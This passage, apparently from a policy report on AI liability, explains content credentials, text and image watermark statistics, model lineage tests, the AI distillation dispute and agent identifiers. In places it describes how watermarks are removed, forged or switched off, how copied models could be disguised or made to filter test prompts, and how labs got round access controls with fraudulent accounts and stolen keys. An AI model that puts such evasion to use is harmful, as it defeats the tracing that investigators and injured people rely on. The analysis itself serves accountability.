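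If there is no credential, she learns almost nothing. OpenAI warns in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploads, format changes and screenshots can destroy this kind of metadata. The pharmacy customer's screenshot, for example, would carry no credential from the assistant.

### Watermarks in images and sound

An image watermark is a pattern in the pixels that is too faint for a viewer to see but that a detector can recognise. It holds less detail than the credential, but because it is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot that destroys the credential. OpenAI has used both since May 2026, when it began adding SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to the images its tools generate. It extended SynthID to audio in July.

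*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes trials of watermark detectors on 10,000 images under 30 common transformations, with the detectors set to wrongly flag about 0.1% of unmarked images. The trials also measured whether a detector could recover a payload, a short message hidden in the picture. Unlike a plain watermark, which shows only that a mark is present, a payload can carry information such as a model's version number.

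OpenAI's public checking tool looks for both the credential and the watermark. If it finds neither, it reports no conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made the image, because someone may have removed the marks or another company's system may have made it.

### The mathematics of a text watermark

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark has to affect the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one at random, favouring those with high scores. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed tilting this draw in a way that a detector can recognise later:

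1. A fixed rule turns the previous token into a number, which splits the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
2. The program adds a bonus to the score of every green token.
3. The model draws the next token, and the program makes a new split for the one after it.

The main experiment used a bonus of 2, which multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the chance of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. The bonus has little effect when one word is clearly right. If "Obama" has a 99.9% chance of following "Barack", that chance falls only to 99.3% even when "Obama" is red and every alternative is green.

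The detector does not need the model. It uses the same rule to recreate the lists and counts the green tokens in the text. If the lists contain a share *γ* of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of *T* tokens should have about *γT* green ones by chance. The detector measures how far the actual count, *G*, exceeds that number:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation in the count. In a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green (*γ* = 0.5), chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, then *z* = 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

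Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested treating any text that scores above 4 as marked, which should give about three false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts. At that threshold they detected 98.4% of 200-token news-style passages from a small model. Most of the passages they missed were highly predictable, often because the model was repeating human writing it had memorised.

The score depends heavily on the length of the text. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, the score is 6.0 for 400 tokens but only 2.1 for 50, which is too weak to rely on. Mixing the text with other writing also lowers the score. If someone pastes the 200-token passage into an essay with 800 tokens of her own, the expected count is 530 green tokens out of 1,000, and the score falls to 1.9.

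The formula can also underestimate false alarms. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written biography that repeats the name 50 times will collect 50 green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose counting each repeated pair only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work which found that the *z*-score produces more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts. A court should therefore want an error rate measured on real human writing as well as the calculated one.

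### SynthID-Text and the newest detection results

Google has marked text from its Gemini products since 2024 with SynthID-Text, which can do this without changing the model's word probabilities. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities. A secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a random-looking number for each candidate. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament that favours higher numbers, and the winner becomes the next token. A detector with the key recalculates the numbers for a finished text and checks whether their average is higher than expected by chance.

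In the setting that developers report using, the watermark doesn't change how likely each wording of a single answer is. If only one token is suitable, the candidates are all the same and the tournament between them has no effect. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google compared marked and unmarked text in about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' feedback. That trial is better evidence about quality than about how often a detector would find the mark.

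Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, independently tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. They set the detector to give false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts. It found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages and in 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. The watermark changed prose quality no more than rerunning the same prompt did.

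The watermark was much harder to detect in computer code. The detector did barely better than guessing, partly because code leaves the model few choices and partly because most samples were short. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. With the watermark on, one model's success rate on programming problems fell by about three percentage points, while the other model showed no measurable loss.

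OpenAI reports better figures for textGrain, the text watermark it announced in October 2026. At the same false-alarm rate, its detector found about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones, according to *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026). These results do not show that textGrain is twice as good, because OpenAI tested its own system and the two sets of tests used different models and texts. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple averaging detector, and the trained one that Google distributes may do better.

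Evidence for a court has to meet a higher standard, and *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) concludes that the three watermarks it tested do not meet it. Each detector identified between 17% and 30% of the texts carrying its own watermark. The tested version of SynthID-Text gave an uncertain result 80% of the time and had a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. One false alarm was for a standard typing-test sentence. The SynthID-Text results come from one public configuration and are weak evidence of how Google's own detector performs.

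Google's trained detector estimates the probability that a text is marked, but that estimate depends on its training examples. *TextSeal* (2026) instead calculates a *z*-score from the average of the random-looking numbers. It argues that legal use requires a provable false-alarm rate, since a false positive may amount to a wrongful accusation. This approach is better for a lawsuit, even if a trained detector finds more marks.

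### Searching the developer's own log

A developer that stores its models' outputs can identify them without statistical tests. It records each answer with the time, the account and the model version, and searches these records when someone disputes where a text came from. Storing only a cryptographic fingerprint of each answer saves space, but then changing one comma prevents a match. Finding edited copies requires storing the full text, which creates privacy problems.

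A match in the log for a long, distinctive passage is strong evidence that the system produced it, and unlike a watermark, the match can identify the account. Matching also works for code and facts, where watermarks are weak. A short answer such as "Yes, you can take them together" may appear in the log thousands of times, so the pharmacy customer would also need to match the time or the account.

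If a search of a developer's output log finds no match for an unedited text, that is good evidence that the developer's system did not write it, provided the log is complete and covers the right dates. If the company erases its log after 30 days, finding no match proves nothing about an answer from last year. People outside the company cannot easily check whether the log meets these conditions, and the company may be the defendant in the case.

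### Why most detections can be wrong

Suppose a website checks a million documents, of which 1% carry a watermark. Its detector flags 90% of the marked documents and 1% of the unmarked ones. The detector then flags 9,000 of the 10,000 marked documents and 9,900 of the 990,000 unmarked ones, so more than half of its detections are wrong.

The result depends on the false-alarm rate and the number of marked documents. In every row of this table, the detector finds 90% of the marks.

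| Marked documents per million | False-alarm rate | Correct detections | False alarms | Share of detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 500,000 | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

On 200-token passages, the detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested would do worse than the first row. It would find 3,900 of the marked documents, and only 28% of its detections would be correct. OpenAI gave the number of false alarms at large scale as one of its reasons for not releasing a text watermark in 2024.

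A lawsuit is usually closer to the last row than the first, because a court examines one document and already has some reason to think a particular model wrote it. If the other evidence puts that probability at 50%, a detection raises it to about 99%. A watermark is therefore much better for confirming a suspicion about a document than for searching the internet for AI-generated text.

A missing mark is weaker evidence than a detected one. With the 39% detection rate, finding no mark in a 200-token passage lowers the probability that the model wrote it only from 50% to about 38%. Even this small drop assumes that the model marked all its text and that nobody edited the passage.

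### Removing and forging marks

People can remove or forge marks. Light editing usually leaves a text watermark detectable in a long passage, while heavy rewriting and translation can destroy it. Nemecek and colleagues describe a mathematical result showing that an attacker who can judge the quality of texts and generate alternative versions can remove any watermark that does not reduce the text's quality. The result assumes the attacker has both abilities, so it does not show that every user can remove every mark.

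Predictable text also limits watermarking. When only one next token is acceptable, a model cannot use that token to carry a signal without making a mistake. A better detector does not help, because the token contains no signal to detect.

Forgery matters more for liability, because a false mark could make an innocent developer a defendant. Most text watermarks use the same secret key for marking and detection, so anyone who obtained the key could put the developer's mark on text that its model never produced. Nemecek and colleagues note that some published schemes avoid this by letting anyone check a mark with a public key that cannot create one. Developers using the usual design have good reason to keep the key secret, but this leaves a possible defendant in control of the test for its own mark.

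A genuine mark can also mislead. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a document translated by its model Claude carries a mark because Claude chose every word of the translation, but the ideas, including any defamatory claims, may be entirely the human author's. The watermark shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

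### The legal duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form as artificially generated or manipulated. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that, under the amended Act, systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older systems had until 2 December.

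This duty can fall on a company that did not train the model. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* defines a provider to include a business that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The software firm in the pharmacy example would therefore be the assistant's provider, even though the model's developer is better placed to add the watermark.

Businesses that use AI professionally have a separate duty to label what they publish. They must label deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people, places or events, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has properly reviewed it, and checking the spelling does not count as review. The rules do not cover purely personal use. Companies that break them face fines of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,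 whichever is higher.

According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the EU's AI Office enforces the rules when the same company provides both the model and the system, and when a system is built into a very large platform. National authorities cover the rest. The AI Office would therefore handle ChatGPT, while a national authority would handle the pharmacy assistant.

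A voluntary code explains how to comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). A company that does not follow the code must show that its own method meets the legal requirements.

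California's rules took effect in the same week as the EU's, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. The state's AI Transparency Act covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must mark images, video and audio with a hidden disclosure of the company, the system's name and version, and the time of creation. They must also offer the public a free detection tool. The Act does not require marks in text.

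The Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* lists China among the other countries with rules on AI-generated material. China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A provider may give a user content without the visible label if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

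The Californian and Chinese rules are more useful than Article 50(2) to someone who wants to sue, because they require the hidden mark to identify a provider, while the European rule requires only a sign that AI was involved. A European watermark will often identify the developer anyway, since each developer uses its own key. But a claimant who does not know which model produced a text may have to ask every developer to test it.

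### Whether companies comply

About 190 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the European code by the end of July. Signing is only a promise to follow the code, and the companies have carried it out in different ways.

By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, many of them from before August. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably under some settings. Anthropic marks text worldwide, including text that other companies generate through its programming interface. OpenAI's watermark applies automatically only to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. The Indian Express's *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that the feature is off for businesses that build products on OpenAI's models until they turn it on. If the software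 firm used one of OpenAI's models and left the feature off, the answer the pharmacy customer received would have no mark.

TikTok reports labels on more than 3 billion videos, based on creators' disclosures, its own detection systems, credentials and watermarks. Nobody can calculate the rate of compliance from this figure without knowing how many AI-generated videos went unlabelled.

Nobody outside the companies can fully check their text watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had released matched samples of marked and unmarked text, its detector's settings or its error rates on real users' writing. A company could switch off its watermark for code, where it hardly works, without outsiders knowing. Doing so might be lawful, because the AI Act requires marks to be reliable only as far as technically feasible.

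*Watermarking* proposes audits that set separate limits for two errors: attributing a text to a system that did not write it, and failing to attribute it to the system that did. Separate limits would be more informative than a single accuracy figure because the two errors hurt different people. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Europe does not yet have a body to accredit such audits or an agreed test for auditors to use.

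There has been little time to gather evidence from enforcement, since the transition period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Companies also have some commercial reason to do no more than the law requires. After Anthropic announced its watermark in August, the business press reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions in protest.

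### Where marking helps oversight

The 2023 open letter called for marking partly to help distinguish real content from synthetic content, and this is still its best use. A fraudster might use a commercial service to imitate a finance director's voice and send an employee a recording that requests a payment. If the service added a watermark, the employee's company could detect the deception before paying. If the company pays anyway, investigators can use the watermark to identify the developer, whose logs may show which account made the recording.

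Marks also help in disputes over who wrote something. A developer accused of producing a defamatory article can test a long passage with its own key, and a detection would make the accusation hard to deny. If it finds nothing, it has some evidence in its favour, but given the 38% figure, that evidence may be weak. Others have limited access to detectors. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, police, journalists, researchers and similar organisations, and to some business customers. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. An injured customer would probably need a court order or help from one of these groups.

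For harmful advice, a mark would solve only a small part of the pharmacy customer's problem, because she already knows that the assistant answered her. If the software firm switched between several developers' models and kept no records, a watermark might show which model wrote the answer, and it would survive retyping the text from her screenshot. But a 50-token answer is probably too short for the watermark to be detected. Even a perfect mark would not show that the model was defective or that the developer was careless. Anthropic states that its watermark does not change who is legally responsible for an output.

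Better marking doesn't give developers more reason to be careful when victims already know which company's system harmed them. It may also put compliant developers at a disadvantage, since a company with a reliable watermark is easier to sue than one whose text nobody can trace. The fines for breaching Article 50 help to offset this.

The most serious harms from highly capable systems may leave little for a detector to find. A criminal can use a model to write malicious software, but the tested watermark barely works on code. If a model explains a dangerous laboratory procedure, the explanation may never leave the user's computer. When an agent breaks into a network, investigators need to identify the model behind its actions, but those actions may include no marked text.

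Open-weight models create an even larger gap. A text watermark such as SynthID-Text is added as the software chooses each token, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls that software and can switch the watermark off. Users of an open image generator can do the same when a separate step adds the mark. A law can require the original developer to include marking in the software it releases, but criminals can still disable it.

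## Tracing models and agents to their source

Switching off a watermark does not change the model that wrote the text, so investigators who can get a copy of the model, or at least query it, can still try to work out where it came from. If an agent has acted on the internet, they can look for an identifier in the records of the services it used.

A model's origin can determine who is liable for the harm it causes. Suppose the software firm in the pharmacy example claims that it trained its assistant from scratch, when in fact it downloaded an open-weight model and trained it a little further on medical texts. If the customer can prove the connection, she can also sue the original developer, unless the firm altered the model so substantially that the developer is no longer liable for it. Other companies that built on the same model would learn that their products may have the same defect.

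Developers want to trace models to find out who leaked or stole their weights, and whether a competitor has trained a model on their model's answers, a method called distillation. When an agent acts anonymously, the person it harms may not know whom to sue.

### Records made at release

The easiest way to record a model's ancestry is for whoever releases it to state it. On Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, uploaders can add a tag naming the model theirs came from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, treated these tags as the most reliable evidence of parentage they could get. When a tag was missing, the researchers had to infer the parent from the model's name, its description or the similarity of its weights. They found no clear parent for 148 of the 531 small models in one collection, which may mean that those models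 had none or that nobody recorded it.

A formal register could add the name of a responsible company and a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of the weights. A leaked file with the same hash as a registered model is an exact copy, but even slight further training changes the hash.

Registers also depend on honesty. Nikolić and colleagues describe a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have built its own, so that it can ignore the licence. Such a company would leave the parent model's name off the form. A register is more useful when companies have nothing to hide. For example, a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model could use the register to warn everyone who had registered a product built on that model.

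### Fingerprints placed on purpose

The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to require model watermarks, which can work in two ways. A developer can slightly raise or lower a secret selection of the model's weights, but reading that mark requires a copy of the model. Or the developer can train the model to give a fixed answer to a secret, meaningless prompt, then test a suspect model by sending it that prompt.

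Suppose a developer plants 20 such prompts, and an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the expected answer to each. If those chances are independent, that model would match three or more only about once in a million tests.

Marks can also distinguish between copies of the same model. If Meta had put a different mark in each approved user's copy of LLaMA, the leaked file might have shown whose copy it was. Investigators could have started with that user, although a thief could have taken the file from an innocent user.

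Nikolić and colleagues note that planting a mark requires changes to training, which may make the model worse, and that marks often don't survive later customisation well. Most methods also lack a proven error rate. A developer that reveals its secret prompt in court lets everyone else with a copy of the model learn to block it, so it would need to keep some prompts in reserve.

### Comparing the weights of two models

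An examiner who has the weights of both models can test whether they are related, even if nobody planted an identifying mark in either. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes several ways to do this. One uses the fact that shuffling a neural network's internal units, together with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour. If two developers trained their models separately, the weights should match no better in their original order than after one model's units are randomly shuffled. A fine-tuned copy keeps most of its parent's arrangement, so shuffling makes the match much worse.

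The examiner shuffles the units of one model 99 times and measures its distance from the other model each time. If the original order gives the smallest of the 100 distances, the *p*-value is 1%, meaning that separately trained models would produce such a result about once in 100 comparisons. A company could try to hide a copy by shuffling its units before release, so the paper also includes a more robust test and reports that this test distinguishes related from unrelated models effectively in practice.

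The researchers checked their methods on 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, because public documents showed how those models were related. Access to the weights is likely to be the main obstacle for anyone bringing a lawsuit. A company that sells its model only as an online service doesn't share the weights, so the claimant would need a court to order disclosure.

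### A test with 1,000 prompts

Nikolić and colleagues designed a test that needs only the models' answers:

1. The examiner collects short unfinished sentences that a model could continue in many ways, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate".
2. She gives each one to the suspect, to its possible parent and to several control models, which are models known not to be the suspect's ancestors.
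3. She records the token that each model considers most likely to come next, and counts how often the suspect agrees with each of the others.
4. She checks whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 650 of 1,000 prompts and with unrelated models on 500. If the prompts are independent and 500 is the true average for unrelated models, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 15.8. Then

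*z* = (650 − 500) / 15.8 ≈ 9.5

Chance would almost never produce a score that high. The calculation slightly overstates the score because the 500 is an estimate from a sample. A formula that allows for uncertainty in both counts gives a *z* of about 6.8, which is still extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

Whether the prompts are independent matters more. If the examiner had written only 100 sentences and used ten almost identical versions of each, her 1,000 prompts would provide little more information than 100, and *z* would fall from 9.5 to about 3.

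Comparing the suspect with many controls also makes a false result more likely, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the thresholds. With ten controls, the strictest comparison requires a *p*-value below 0.5%, or a *z* of about 2.6.

The evaluation of the test used two collections of models from Hugging Face. One contained 100 models fine-tuned from ten well-known base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The other contained 383 derived models and 57 base models, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Precision is the share of reported links that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test finds.

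| Prompts per model | Precision, 1–4 billion | Recall, 1–4 billion | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall, under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

An examiner needs fewer prompts if she chooses them well. In Nikolić and colleagues' method, she generates 64 candidates for each prompt and keeps the one on which the known models disagree most. With about 250 prompts chosen this way, she can find as many derived models as with 1,000 ordinary ones. However, each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the prompts are no longer independent and the usual calculation of *z* is no longer guaranteed to be valid.

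### Shared training data and the choice of controls

The test's precision falls as the number of prompts rises, even though a larger sample usually makes a statistical test more accurate. With enough prompts, the test detects small similarities that don't come from copying. Models trained on much of the same text tend to continue a sentence in the same way, even if their developers never exchanged any weights.

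The effect can be large. Pairs of small base models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI trained separately, agreed on 64%. In the worked example, the suspect agreed with its possible parent on 650 of 1,000 prompts. If the examiner had included a control that agreed with the suspect on 640, the difference would have given a *z* of about 0.5, which is no evidence of copying.

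The score of 9.5 therefore shows only that the suspect is closer to the possible parent than to the controls she used. To make a good case for copying, she needs controls that match the possible parent in language, purpose and ability, and as far as possible in training data. For the pharmacy assistant, those would include other medical models and separately trained models from the same developer. She must also check that no control descends from the possible parent, because such a control would agree closely with the suspect and hide a real connection.

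Nikolić and colleagues measured the effect of poor controls by using only four, chosen at random. Precision fell to 55% for the larger models and to below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models.

The best result, a precision close to 100%, came when the test was given a specific parent to check. This result needs some caution because the false parents in that experiment were mostly chosen at random. A developer that accuses a competitor has usually noticed a resemblance already, so the innocent models it accuses will be harder to tell from copies than randomly paired models are.

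A match in answers also cannot show which model came first or whether both came from a third one, so the examiner would need dated release records to settle that. Extensive further training can weaken the resemblance. The largest models in the experiments had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and the experiments did not test copies that a company had deliberately disguised, for example by adding noise to the answers.

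*Stemma* (2026) addresses the problem that the same model can behave differently in two products because each deployer chooses its own instructions and settings. Its method for tracing a suspect model to a possible parent needs only text answers from the suspect, but it needs the parent's scores for each possible next token. Anyone can obtain those scores from an open-weight model, but an injured customer would need the developer's help to get them from a closed one. The method therefore suits a developer looking for copies of its own model better than a customer trying to identify which developer to sue. It also assumes that the suspect's owner has not set up the model to recognise or filter the test questions.

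### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is harder to prove than fine-tuning. The distilled model starts with its own weights, so comparing weights would probably show no connection. Similar answers are weak evidence too, because text from popular chatbots is all over the internet and a developer may have collected it without using the chatbot. In the largest recent dispute, the evidence has come mainly from customer accounts.

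On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was using distillation to take advantage of work by American labs, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

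*Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that MiniMax allegedly accounted for over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The prompts were repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities, which is common in model training but unusual for ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

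In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) widened the accusation to seven companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and accused the company of using them to train several Qwen models. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, each containing the same prompt. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' questions to Claude and saving the answers for training.

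When thousands of accounts send the same unusual prompt, somebody is very probably coordinating them, but it is harder to establish who. According to Anthropic, the labs reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access and disguise where requests come from, and some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It accuses another company, SenseTime, of buying recorded exchanges from outside vendors. A company that only bought such records would never appear in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but nobody independent has confirmed them, and Anthropic holds most of the underlying records.

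The US government sided with Anthropic. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the country's cyber defence agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The agencies said in their advisory that this had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Moonshot declined to comment.

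China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a common and neutral technique, and that some American companies have disclosed using it on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The state-run Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the American advisory contained no evidence.

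The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate. But the ministry does not answer the accusation that the labs used false identities and stolen payment cards to get around Anthropic's terms. Computer Weekly adds that the American labs also face accusations of training on other people's data without permission. This weakens their moral position, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese labs did what Anthropic claims.

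Proof of distillation would help a developer protect its business more than it would help an injured person. Anthropic argues that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. If a criminal used such a model to harm someone, the victim might argue that Anthropic should have stopped the copying sooner. But the lab that trained and released the distilled model would be the more natural defendant, because it decided what safeguards to add. The victim could sue that lab without proving where the model's training data came from.

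### Identifiers for agents

Lineage tests can't be run on actions such as completed payments, so tracing an agent's actions requires giving the agent an identity before it acts. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes a unique identifier that connects an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. The deployer would attach the identifier to the agent's outputs, with an "agent card" for further information about the system.

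In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and his co-authors propose giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, just as an airline can identify one particular Boeing 747. The model's name is not enough because many agents can run on the same model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes the same point about hashes. Two agents from the same release share the hash of their weights, so the hash can narrow a search but can't identify the individual agent.

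An identifier also has to lead to somebody who can answer a claim. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favours unique identifiers that people can generate cryptographically, without a central provider. By themselves, these would not reveal their owners, and a careless operator could generate a new one after every accident. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would link each agent's permanent identifier to a named, accountable human owner and keep tamper-evident records of the agent's significant actions. A victim would still want the name of that person's employer, since an employee can rarely pay for a large loss.

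*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes another benefit of agent identifiers, one that does not depend on lawsuits. A provider could use them to stop the one agent that was causing harm without interrupting service to its other customers. Similarly, a computer's operating system numbers the programs it is running, so an administrator can stop one without shutting down the rest.

### Signed requests and provider logs

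Anyone can copy an identifier, so a website needs a way to check that it is genuine, such as a digital signature like the one on a content credential. Suppose an agent orders $9,000 of office chairs that its user didn't want. Its request to the shop includes its identifier, the time and a signature made with the provider's secret key. The shop checks the signature with the provider's published public key. The time helps the shop reject an old request that somebody has copied and resent.

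The shop still does not know who the agent was working for. It can give the identifier and the time to the provider, which looks them up in its activity log and finds the customer's account. If the provider refuses to name the customer, the shop can ask a court to order it to.

This works only if both companies have kept their records. It can also lead to the wrong person, because anyone using a stolen access key appears in the log as the customer it was stolen from. According to Anthropic, the proxy services in the distillation dispute used keys stolen from legitimate businesses. A court should therefore treat the account name as a reason to investigate and look for other evidence, such as payments and the user's instructions.

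Schemes for identifying AI agents were still at an early stage in November 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded in an update on safeguards that month that it was too early to know whether they would work at scale, given their cost, the difficulty of fitting them into existing systems and the possibility of tampering. Some providers have since begun to check who their customers are. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and that it bans accounts that fail.

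### Anonymity and surveillance

People can read most websites without giving their names, but if every agent carried a permanent identifier, a website could connect a person's question about a disease with her later visit to a political forum. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

Giving each session a new identifier would prevent much of this. Websites would see the provider's signature but could not connect one visit with the next, and only the provider could match the identifier to a customer. Chan and his co-authors consider identifiers most justified where an agent could have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts real people. An agent that only reads public pages could remain anonymous. This is a reasonable compromise in a country with independent courts, but it offers little protection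 to a dissident whose government can order the provider to hand over the customer's name.

Keeping the name with the provider also gives the provider more power. Anthropic's September report shows how much a provider can already see. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it regards as adversaries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The questions that Moonshot allegedly passed to Claude included street-camera footage of one person under surveillance and working passwords from large Chinese companies. The users thought they were using Moonshot's own model and did not know that Anthropic could read their questions.

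Anthropic used this information to find misuse, and argues in its report that providers now see threats that governments don't. That is a benefit, but it is also a good reason to limit by law what providers may look at and how long they may keep it. Tracing the order for office chairs requires only a table of times, identifiers and accounts, which a provider could keep after erasing the conversations.

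### Open development and people who refuse to register

Thousands of students and hobbyists alter open-weight models, and few could afford a lawyer to complete a registration. If a register required safety tests and a responsible company for every altered copy, many would stop publishing or publish anonymously.

Much lighter requirements would provide most of the benefit. A hosting site can calculate a model's hash automatically and ask the uploader to choose the parent model from a list. Lawmakers could reserve the heavier duties for developers of the most capable base models, which are relatively few. Lineage tests could then find some of the missing links between models, at least where owners have not tried to disguise their models. Requirements for agent identifiers also need a limited scope. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that extending identifiers to all software could be infeasible,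 because ordinary programs don't have them.

The most obvious objection to all of these schemes is that criminals will not register. Anthropic's account of the distillation dispute supports this objection, as it describes thousands of accounts opened with false names, disposable email addresses and stolen cards. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer does not need an account.

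Registration can still hinder someone who runs an unregistered agent if the businesses it deals with require registration. A bank could refuse payment instructions from any agent without a valid signature, and so could a company that deals only with agents. But an online shop also serves human customers, and an unregistered agent can pretend to be one of them. The shop would have to check that its human visitors were human, which would inconvenience everybody and might reduce the anonymity that the scheme was supposed to preserve.

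Many harmful agents will belong to people who intended no harm. The company whose agent ordered the chairs has no reason to hide from its provider, and a signature would let the shop find the company within a day. If the owner is a determined criminal, a lineage test may still identify the model he used, provided investigators can recover a copy or query it. His victim might then also be able to sue the model's original developer.

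## When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

A victim can trace a model to its developer, win in court and still collect very little, because the developer doesn't have the money. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court would award. Liability also does less to deter such a company, since it saves nothing by preventing losses it would never have to pay for.

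In the $70m example, the developer faced a 10% chance of causing $1bn of harm, and a $40m safeguard would have halved that chance. Under strict liability, it chose not to release the model, but only because it could have paid the full $1bn. Suppose it could pay only $200m. Its expected payment is then $20m without the safeguard and $10m with it, so the safeguard costs $40m and saves $10m. The developer releases the model without the safeguard and expects to make $50m. The expected harm is still $100m, and victims bear $80m of it.

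The table gives the developer's expected profit under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| The most it could pay | Release without safeguard | Release with safeguard | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | −30 | −20 | 0 |
| $600m | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $200m | 50 | 20 | 0 |

Any developer unable to pay $700m would release this model without the safeguard. A negligence rule would work no better. Even if the court had full information, a developer with $200m would choose $20m in expected damages over spending $40m on care.

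### How much the largest developers could pay

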